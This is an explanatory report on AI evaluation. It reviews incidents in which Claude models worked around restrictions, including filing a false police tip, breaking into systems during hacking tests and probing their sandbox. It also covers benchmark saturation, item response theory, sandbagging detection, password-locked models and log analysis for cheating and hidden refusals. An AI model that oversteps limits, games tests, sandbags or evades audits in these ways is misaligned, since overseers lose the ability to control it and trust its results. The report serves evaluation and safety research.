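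Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-documented case. On July 18, Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned about it in October, when Anthropic told them.

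Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the cases were much less severe than the earlier break-ins during hacking tests. It still turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such actions.

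The cases matter for interpreting alignment tests because they arose from ordinary work. Nobody had threatened to shut Haiku 4.5 down or given it a motive to deceive the police. It was also the other released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test. Inventing a tip is a different fault from blackmail, so one false tip can't show that this training failed, and a low blackmail rate gives no reason to rule out such behaviour.

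It is harder to judge how common these actions are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not report how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected. Ten cases in 1,000 runs would be alarming, while ten in 100 million might be a lower rate than that of mistakes by careful people. Anthropic was still searching when it published, but it could have given provisional counts.

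### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure. Yet in the same document, it rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but higher than for earlier models.

Both statements can be true because risk depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how much damage it does each time. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but each lapse does five times as much damage, the expected damage is two and a half times as high. Risk can therefore rise while the misbehaviour rate falls, even when the test is accurate.

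Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) based its April rating on alignment scores as well as how people used the model, experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and abilities such as keeping secrets. In August, the company raised the rating to "low" because of the incidents during hacking tests, Axios reports.

The October account came two months later, so it didn't affect that decision. It also wouldn't clearly justify another increase, because Anthropic had already seen worse. Anthropic had changed its mind because of a few real events, even though Mythos 5 had done about as well on the company's alignment tests as Mythos Preview, the model it had called its best aligned.

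### Should earlier tests have predicted this?

Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, but it had seen milder versions of the same faults. System cards reported that Mythos Preview had taken reckless actions to complete tasks, and that Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Readers of those system cards would have known what kind of trouble to expect, but probably not that it would involve hours of attacks on real systems.

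A larger sample of ordinary tests would probably not have helped. Anthropic found its first three incidents, involving six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, evaluators who ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one such run. Yet when Anthropic put Mythos 5 in a situation like the one that had caused the trouble, the model misbehaved in 82% of runs, so a dozen runs of the right scenario would have been more informative than thousands of ordinary tests.

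The right scenario to test is easy to identify afterwards. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, and testers might well not have thought of that exact combination. But impossible tasks arise whenever somebody sets up a test wrongly or a user asks for something that can't be done, so a model's response to them is an obvious thing to check.

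Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of a few training exercises designed to teach models to respect limits. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

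In this case, the tests showed a difference in the right direction but were too imprecise for anyone to act on it. That imprecision is enough to explain the failure, without assuming that the model recognized the tests or had been trained on similar cases. Repeating the tests might have made the difference clear, and would have taken little compute compared with training the model twice.

Better measures of the underlying faults might not have been enough either. After the incidents, Anthropic built a test for biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task. The test scores models from 1 to 10, and lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was better than Claude Opus 4.6 and most other earlier models. In the simulated hacking contest, however, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus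 4.6. A developer that used the biased-reasoning score to predict recklessness would have wrongly expected Mythos 5 to be safer than Opus 4.6.

The persistence that Anthropic described in October should have been easier to predict. Another of the new tests gave the model a programming task that it could complete only by probing or leaving its sandbox, the closed environment where it works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A test doesn't need to be subtle to detect a tendency that appears in more than half of runs. If Anthropic had run this test in the spring, it would have had good reason to restrict internet access before July.

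### Can better evidence restore the lost information?

Optimists about alignment testing can reply that all these failures are fixable. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, look inside the model, and study what it does in real use. Experiments so far give this reply some support.

More realistic tests have already produced results that the old ones missed, and Anthropic now includes its hacking-contest and sandbox scenarios in its standard pre-release testing. But realism is hard to maintain, because an automated auditor has to invent a convincing world as it goes along. An AI system writes the messages from simulated people, and they may read that way. As models get better at noticing such details, the auditor has to improve just to stay equally convincing.

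One way to avoid this problem is to start from a real event. Anthropic cut off transcripts of its incidents just before a harmful action and had various models choose the next step. In one transcript, at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in 100%. But in a transcript from an unreleased research model, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time and Opus 5 almost never. A developer that had used only the first transcript would have concluded that Opus 5 was safer than Mythos 5.1.

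These replays use evidence from the real internet, so they avoid much of the problem of unconvincing simulations. But each model inherits a history written by a different model and makes only one choice. A model that would never have got into the situation by itself might still behave badly once placed in it, and one that holds back once might misbehave later.

Evaluators can also check a test by running it on a model they know to be misaligned. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and made the technical steps easy, so that a model's willingness would matter more than its skill. None of the eight released models tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit faulty scoring did in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of misaligned model, which makes the released models' results more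 informative.

Anthropic's general audit did less well on a check of this kind. An Opus model that the company had trained to exploit faulty scoring passed the audit, and its overall score improved slightly. This is some of the strongest evidence that a good audit result can be uninformative, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Developers should run such checks routinely and publish the results. They would still need several models misaligned in different ways, since a fault that develops by accident may not resemble one introduced on purpose.

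Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle reveal that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. So far it has mostly added modest support to other evidence. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during its incident, the results only weakly suggested that the model was less sure of being in a simulation than it claimed. The probes that Heidari and colleagues built separated tests from conversations on average but were unreliable for single prompts. Developers could use such methods to choose transcripts for closer review, but they can't yet rely on them to confirm that a model believed a test was real.

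Records of real use are the most valuable of these sources because they show the behaviour that the tests are supposed to predict. Anthropic searched its records and found actions that no test had been designed to detect. But such evidence arrives late and covers only situations that have already occurred. To estimate from it how often a model misbehaves, a developer also has to count the runs in which the model could have misbehaved but didn't.

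Each discovery in these records can become a new test, and developers will then want to train against it. Anthropic is already expanding its training on impossible tasks. This is sensible, but Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that it will make good scores on the company's new impossible-task tests less informative. Anthropic could withhold some scenarios from the people who design the training and test models on them only just before release. If a model did much better on the familiar scenarios than on the reserved ones, the gap would roughly measure how much of its good behaviour came from practice.

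## How can scores show that a set of tests has been outgrown?

Ulurmak and Kurban point out that no single score marks the point of saturation. A test may still be useful when the best model scores 95%. Five models that score between 91% and 99% on 10,000 questions clearly differ, but a short test may be unable to distinguish five models that all score about 60%.

Researchers can use the scores more carefully in two ways. They can calculate a saturation index, which compares the gap between the best models' scores with the random error in those scores. They can also use item response theory to estimate how precisely a set of questions can measure a model of a given ability.

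### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation with an index that uses the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

gap = s₁ − s₅

standard error = √[s₁(1 − s₁) ÷ √n + s₅(1 − s₅) ÷ √n]

R = gap ÷ standard error

index = e^(−R²)

The standard error is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. When the real gap is small by comparison, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1, and the index falls toward 0 as the gap grows.

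Suppose the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth-best 0.90 on a benchmark with 100 questions. The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions, so it is √(0.0475 ÷ 10 + 0.09 ÷ 10), or about 0.117. R, the score gap divided by the standard error, is 0.05 ÷ 0.117, or 0.43, and the index is about 0.83. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the standard error falls to 0.037, R rises to 1.35 and the index falls to about 0.16. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high, so only the shorter benchmark is highly saturated.

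Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, whereas the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. They chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never appear saturated. With the usual formula, the 100-question benchmark would have an index of 0.16 instead of 0.83.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. When they switched to the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them kept the same label on a five-step scale from very low to very high. When they compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, 48% kept the same label. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for showing that a particular one is saturated.

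The labels are also strict. A benchmark counts as highly saturated only if the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. A gap of 1.9 standard errors isn't statistically significant by conventional standards, yet it gives an index of only about 0.03. A low index therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can separate the best models.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found that 29, or nearly half, were highly saturated, including 14 with very high saturation. This proportion is a rough estimate because the labels change easily.

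Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests. That probably happens, but models would also outgrow a fixed test by becoming more capable.

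Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. A longer test therefore gets a lower index than a shorter one with identical scores, as in the example above. More questions do reduce random error, so the advantage is real to some extent. It would be fairer to leave out the number of questions and see whether the best models' scores are still further apart on larger benchmarks.

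The most surprising finding is that private test sets showed no benefit, but the study included too few of them to show whether secrecy helps. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If someone picked four of the 60 at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none was highly saturated. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated, a simple count would have fallen just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone, because it can prevent memorisation but can't stop models from improving.

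The study compared 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options to 31 with open-ended answers and found no meaningful difference in saturation. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of a similar age, but this comparison is less certain because the crowdsourced ones were older on average.

Most of these benchmarks test general ability, but some safety tests have the same problem. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, includes four datasets that test whether models refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* reports average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of them. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the models well, with an average of 67%. Readers could not tell from a combined score alone that most of the tests had stopped distinguishing between models.

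### Why the index cannot settle a rule-out

The saturation index compares models with one another, but a rule-out compares one model with a capability threshold. In these two invented tests, each with 1,000 questions, the developer considers a score of 50% or more a sign of danger:

| | Best score | Fifth-best score | Saturation index | Is the best model below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
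| Test A | 20% | 17% | 0.91 | Yes |
| Test B | 75% | 40% | Below 0.001 | No |

Test A has a very high index because the five best models have nearly the same score on it, but it can still support a rule-out if the threshold was sound. Test B separates the models very well but can no longer support a rule-out.

Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for cases like Test A, where the models score close together but well below the highest possible score. Their index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A developer who discarded Test A because of its index would lose a test that can still rule out a capability. They may also lose a good future test, since a stagnant test may become useful again when a new kind of model appears.

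The index is more relevant when a developer argues that a new model is no more capable than one already judged safe enough. If the index is high, similar scores only weakly support that argument, because the test might miss a real difference. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) note that Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but were more than 20% apart on a harder successor, SuperGPQA.

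The index is also hard to calculate for many dangerous-capability evaluations. It requires scores from five leading models, but a system card often compares a new model with only a few others from the same company.

### How item response theory measures precision

Item response theory can assess a test even when only one new model has taken it, provided that researchers have already estimated how difficult the questions are. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

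P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model four units above it has a 98% chance.

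The information that a question provides about a model's ability is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

A question provides the most information when P, the model's chance of passing it, is 50%, and close to none when the model is almost certain to pass or fail, because evaluators learn little from a result they could have predicted. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions.

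For a test of 50 questions, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the results are:

| Model's ability | Expected score | Information per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.06 |

At an ability of 4, the margin of error is about two units in either direction, so the test can barely distinguish the model from one with an ability of 2 or 6. To measure this model as precisely as one with an ability of 0, evaluators would need about 700 questions of the same kind, but only 50 questions with a difficulty of 4.

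The best difficulty depends on what the test is for. To compare the newest models, evaluators need questions that those models pass about half the time. To rule out a dangerous capability, they need questions that a model at the capability threshold would pass about half the time. The second kind of test may measure a very strong model imprecisely but still show clearly that the model is over the threshold.

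### Can the method rescue a saturated test?

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six safety benchmarks. In most of them, "ability" means how reliably a model responds safely. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 dialogues in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that the method can still separate models after their scores have saturated.

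This is true of those two models, because the first responded unsafely 43 times and the second only once. It is much less convincing for models near the very top. If all 1,000 questions were alike and had a slope of 1, a model with one failure would have an estimated ability 1.1 units higher than a model with three. But the standard error at that level is about 1, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and a single marking error would matter nearly as much. Item response theory widens the gaps between top scores without adding any information beyond what is in the answers.

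The calculation also assumes that one ability determines how well a model does on every question. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Evaluators should therefore calculate a test's precision separately for each ability, because models may have outgrown the questions that measure one ability but not those that measure another.

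Item response theory can also reveal suspicious answer patterns. For example, a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones may be sandbagging, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling models to be extremely cautious because they were being evaluated. When the models were cautious only on certain questions, the method flagged 80% to 100% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When they were cautious throughout, it flagged only 35%, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary but more cautious model.

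Comparing the models' estimated abilities with their earlier results caught 84% of the runs in which they were cautious throughout. However, a developer testing a new model has no earlier results for comparison. The models in this experiment were also following instructions, and a model that hid its behaviour without being told to might vary its answers more carefully. So although an unusual pattern is a good reason to investigate, the absence of one gives little reassurance.

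### Too few models to calibrate the questions

Large educational tests have thousands of test takers, enough to estimate each question's difficulty and slope accurately. AI benchmarks often have more questions than models, which makes these estimates less reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and estimated the slopes in each. The 25 HarmBench questions with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 38% of that steepness in the other, so many had seemed informative largely by chance. When the researchers added a statistical correction that discourages extreme estimates, the figure rose to 76%.

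Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined this problem by simulating results under 18,000 sets of conditions, based on patterns in six real benchmarks. They then compared four methods of recovering the models' abilities and the questions' properties. Classical methods sometimes became impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question estimates, particularly when there were few models or when the models' abilities were skewed or clustered. A saturated leaderboard may well have a cluster of strong models, so item response theory could be least reliable on saturated benchmarks, where evaluators most need it.

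Running the same models more often doesn't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeating questions can measure one model more precisely but doesn't add another test taker. Several versions of the same model may also add less information than the same number of unrelated models, because they're likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses. With the data now available, evaluators can use item response theory to detect that a test has become several times less precise, but they shouldn't put much weight on small differences between models.

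Reducing a test to a few informative questions can also make it go out of date sooner. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks, which would cut the cost by at least 97%. They caution that the same questions may not be informative for future models, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, gives a similar warning.

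*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a set of five benchmarks that researchers chose using 132 older models. The set still ranked models well as the number of models grew to 203. But when the researchers selected individual questions, their method tended to discard those that nearly every current model failed. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, those questions may give the first warning about a later model, so developers who use a short test should keep the full version and run it on each major new model.

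### Questions that become relatively easier

Evaluators can compare two generations of models on one scale only if the questions keep the same relative difficulty for both generations. Checking this is a practical way to test measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in both groups.

Suppose a test has easy questions with a difficulty of 0 and hard ones with a difficulty of 3, estimated from older models' results. A new model passes 88% of the easy questions, which suggests an ability of 2. The curve predicts that it will pass 27% of the hard ones. If new models consistently pass 50% instead, the hard questions have become one unit easier relative to the easy ones. The new models may have a new skill or better tools, or they may have seen the hard questions in training.

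This check can't detect a change that affects every question equally. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so if memorisation made every question one unit easier, the results would look the same as if the models' ability had risen by one unit. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that the two generations are comparable.

A shift towards harder tasks can also be an illusion. *CurveShift* uses METR's data to compare models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Before then, success on tasks that take people more than four hours rose by 0.3 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by 21 points a year, while success on tasks that take them less than a minute stopped improving. These figures make it look as if the newer models became especially good at long tasks.

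But a single steadily rising ability would produce much the same pattern. Scores change slowly when an AI model fails or passes nearly everything and quickly in between, so the fastest improvement moves to harder tasks as models get better. A statistical model with only one ability predicted an increase of 13 points a year on the longest tasks, well over half of the actual increase. The newer AI models also used newer tools, so the rest may not come from the models. This matters for explaining the improvement, but less for ruling out a dangerous capability, because an attacker would have the new tools too.

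To separate the effect of the models from that of their tools, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models solve without tools. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems, then used those estimates to predict the models' success on the hard ones. Newer models did better than predicted by about 0.4 units, enough to raise the success rate from about 18% to 25%.

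The effect is modest, and it shrank by about two-thirds when the researchers left out OpenAI's models. It may not apply to new developers or to tasks other than contest programming. Still, if a developer had set a threshold of 20% on hard problems of this kind and estimated a model's score from easier ones, an error of seven points could lead it to clear the model by mistake.

Developers have to plan for such comparisons, because companies eventually withdraw old models, and then nobody can test them again. Developers should save each model's answer to every question, not just its total score.

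### Rules for retiring a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide, while still creating a benchmark, when to revise or retire it. This is particularly important for safety tests, because a developer who decides only after seeing the results can dismiss an alarming score by calling the test too easy, or keep using an outdated test because its results are convenient.

A test may need a separate rule for each of its uses. Suppose a developer uses a 50-question test to rule out a danger and sets the threshold at 80%. A model that scores 72% is below the threshold, but the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so its true success rate on such questions could be 84%. A cautious developer would rule out the danger only if the score plus its margin of error were below 80%, which means the model could answer no more than 33 of the 50 questions correctly. This margin covers only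 chance, so the developer would also need to leave room for poor elicitation.

To decide when to stop comparing models, the developer could set a limit on the standard error. If the limit is 0.5 and all 50 questions have a slope of 1 and the same difficulty, the standard error reaches the limit when a model scores about 91%. A rule based on the saturation index would also have to specify how many models to compare and how to calculate the standard error, since those choices can affect whether the test counts as saturated. A third rule could require the developer to recalibrate the test if some questions become easier relative to the rest.

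Developers also need time to build a replacement. If Anthropic had planned to start replacing the hacking benchmark Cybench when a model reached 75%, it would have started in November 2025, less than three months before it declared the test saturated. Scores can jump within a single generation, as they did on ExploitBench after Claude Opus 4.8, so it would be safer to have a harder test ready before the current one shows any sign of saturation.

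Wang and colleagues propose an automatic rule for when to write new questions. They first estimate the difficulty of a set of questions using nine reference models. If a new model's ability is outside the range of those nine, a search program writes new questions that the model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new questions, which places those questions on the same difficulty scale as the originals.

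The rule is clear and nobody can adjust it to suit a particular result, but it works less well for a model far ahead of the others. If the new model is three units above the strongest reference model, that reference model will pass a typical new question only about 5% of the time, or twice in 40 attempts, so the estimated difficulty would depend on a handful of successes. The method also suits short prompts, such as harmful requests that a model should refuse, much better than week-long research projects, which no program can yet produce and mark so cheaply.

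A rule that counts a test as outgrown only once scores are very high can fail if the test has errors. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that the grading for many frequently failed tasks rejected correct solutions. Models may never get close to 100% on such a test, however capable they become. Developers should also have experts check any questions that all the strongest models fail.

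Finally, the rule should state what the developer will conclude when it retires a test. If the model passed, the developer should assume it may have the dangerous capability until other evidence rules that out. Without that condition, retiring a test could just remove an unwelcome result from the next system card.

Governments that write particular benchmarks into rules face a similar problem. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn that regulators often can't update those rules as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They suggest a public index that tracks saturation continuously, although it would be only as reliable as the leaderboards that supply its data. Regulators could also require developers to publish and follow a rule for when to retire each test, so that tests could change without a change in the law.

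## What signs of an outgrown test do the scores not show?

Even a good rule for retiring tests can mislead a developer if the scores are wrong or omit something important. Most scores record only whether a model completed each task. Transcripts also show how the model attempted it, including its reasoning, messages and use of tools. Evaluators can use transcripts to estimate ability after scores have bunched together, and to check whether a model cheated, refused or ran into a broken task. They can also test their methods on a model whose hidden abilities they already know, or compare test results with performance on real work.

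### Estimating ability from easy questions

Two models may both answer an easy question correctly but differ in how well they work through it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tested whether such differences predict how the models will do on harder questions.

The researchers used past benchmarks and models to recreate the situation evaluators face when a test saturates. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used seven or eight models from one half-year as references for predicting the abilities of the next group. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers measured true ability by applying item response theory to the remaining, harder questions. They then tried to predict that ability from transcripts of up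 to 100 saturated questions in each subject, using only transcripts with correct answers so that mistakes could not reveal which models were weaker.

The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and hacking. The researchers compared four methods that used the transcripts against a baseline that ignored them and assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models.

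| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without transcripts | 1.37 |
| A language model scores each transcript separately | 1.01 |
| A program converts each transcript into numbers that represent its content | 1.01 |
| A program measures simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| A language model compares transcripts in pairs | 0.26 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured ability. An error of 0.26 means the predictions were typically off by about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. A half-unit increase in ability would raise a 50% chance of passing a typical question to roughly 62%.

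The most accurate method was pairwise judging, in which a language model judges which of two transcripts shows more ability. The researchers convert these comparisons into an estimate using the known abilities of the reference models. No other method was significantly better than the baseline overall. Length and writing style predicted ability poorly, so the judge was probably responding to more than those.

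However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better on average than the previous group. In coding, the models from early 2026 were about one unit better. Assuming that coding ability would rise as much as it had in the previous half-year would have given an error of about 0.14 for these models, the same as pairwise judging's average error in coding over both periods.

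The transcripts added more information in late 2025, when the coding models differed so much that even a perfect forecast of their average would have left an error of about 0.6. Pairwise judging had an error of at most 0.28 for that group. These comparisons are approximate because they use the study's overall ability estimates, which include the easy questions. They suggest that pairwise judging can distinguish between models of the same generation, but that it improves on a sensible forecast by less than the fivefold shown in the table.

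Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline in coding and hacking, but not in science or mathematics taken separately. It also depended on seeing the model's reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning in the hacking transcripts, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding tool use had a similar effect. Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, so a developer can apply the method better than an outside evaluator. Outsiders could still learn something, since even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding for all six private models the researchers tried.

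### Why the method failed on reasoning models

The researchers also tried to predict the abilities of earlier models. The early 2025 group included the first reasoning models, while the references from late 2024 included none. In mathematics, pairwise judging had an error of 0.24 for the group's three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for its five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With an error of that size, a model estimated to have a 10% chance of solving a hard problem would actually have a 48% to 69% chance.

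The size of the improvement does not seem to explain this, because in the main results pairwise judging was about as accurate for models far ahead of the strongest reference model as for models close to it. Part of the explanation may be that pairwise judging relies on a link between how a model works and how capable it is, and that link can change with a new kind of model. For example, repeated checking and changes of direction might suggest confusion in an older model but help a reasoning model reach the right answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the reasoning still left an error of 3.37.

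The researchers estimate the method's reliability with the usual check, which leaves out one reference model at a time and predicts its ability from the others. When all the reference models are of the older kind, this check shows only how well the method works on that kind, so it would not have revealed the problem. Evaluators could recalibrate the method by measuring several models of the new kind on harder tasks, but at first there may be only one such model, and it may be the one whose safety the developer is trying to judge.

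Pairwise judging was also unreliable in less dramatic periods, failing to improve on the baseline in four of the ten science and mathematics cases that the researchers tested. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to build a harder test, but a low one is less useful for clearing a model, which may only be working in an unfamiliar way. A sandbagging model might also solve easy problems clumsily on purpose, but the researchers did not test this.

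### Cheating, broken tasks and hidden refusals

Transcripts can also show that a score is wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, each containing a transcript, the agent's original instructions and the grader's decision. They compared the problems they found with reports from METR, AISI and others.

Some agents score too high because they find a shortcut. In hacking tests, agents have found the hidden text in blog posts about the challenge. In software tests, they have copied the fix from a later version of the same program. A failed attempt to cheat doesn't affect the score, but it can still show how a model behaves. METR found that OpenAI's o3 had searched for a solution that was in a file's metadata but failed to find it.

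Other scores are too low. A scoring error in a set of its tasks caused METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict marking on another benchmark similarly lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. Models also sometimes refuse a task openly and sometimes stop trying without explanation, and graders usually count both as failures. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the silent refusals are the greater problem because they look like inability, and an attacker who got around the model's safety training would not face them.

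A broken task can make an alignment evaluation look reassuring too. If a honeypot offers a model the chance to delete a file but the delete command doesn't work, the model may appear to have behaved well. Evaluators should check the log to confirm that the model could have misbehaved.

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that almost no model completed and tasks where more capable models did relatively worse. They then had language models judge whether the agent should have passed, based on the instructions, the log and the official answer but not the score. Finally, they checked each case by hand.

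Of the 50 airline customer-service tasks, 25 had faults. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25, the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

That increase implies that the models averaged less than 2% on the discarded tasks. Discarding tasks that models fail always raises the score, so the correction depends on how accurate the manual check was. If five of the 25 were actually fair but hard, the corrected average would be about 34%. Either way, the original score was far too low. With so many faulty tasks, even an excellent agent might not score much above 50%, so a developer could think the test had plenty of room left when models had almost reached its real maximum.

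The remaining tasks also revealed differences that the scores did not show. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the airline's policy under pressure from a persistent customer.

Kirgis and colleagues agree that better tests would help, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. OpenAI's models took an unforeseen shortcut when they broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Language models have to read most of the logs, and they make mistakes too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task. This argument is convincing for obvious cheating, such as copying an answer from a website, but less so when the agent may be concealing something and is as capable as the model checking it.

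Evaluators need to decide what they are looking for before they analyze logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example in which researchers used logs to check that an evaluation on the 40 Cybench challenges had worked as intended. That check requires knowing what the agents were told and which tools they had. The standard of proof also depends on the purpose. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can delete a company's database, so evaluators can search broadly and accept many false alarms. But to estimate how far cheating raised a score, they need to know how often their method misses real cheating and how often it flags innocent cases.

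### Testing the testers with known hidden abilities

A log may not show that a model could have done better. Evaluators can check whether their elicitation methods would reveal a hidden ability by trying them on a model in which someone has deliberately hidden one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an early version of this check. Researchers train a model to perform well on a task if the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then try to bring out the hidden ability without the password, for example by training the model further.

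Suppose a locked model passes 80% of tasks with the password and 10% without it. If evaluators raise its score without the password to 66%, they have recovered 56 of the 70 hidden percentage points, or 80%. If they reach only 24%, they have recovered 20%, and a low score from a new model tested with the same methods would be weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability.

Successfully recovering a hidden skill is less conclusive, because a skill hidden artificially may be easier to recover than one hidden naturally. The 2024 study warns that the researchers had specifically trained the hidden skill into the model, which might make it easier to bring out. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, may also work less well on a real model that never tries the hidden skill. Because a password unlocks the skill, the check covers only abilities that some prompt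 could bring out.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the researchers have locked the model, so evaluators should try several kinds of lock. A method can catch one kind of concealment and miss another, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in 2026 with models told to be cautious. Evaluators should also repeat the check with each new generation of models, since methods that work on one model may fail on a stronger one.

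### Comparing scores with real work

A test can have none of these faults and still be a poor guide to what a model can do elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

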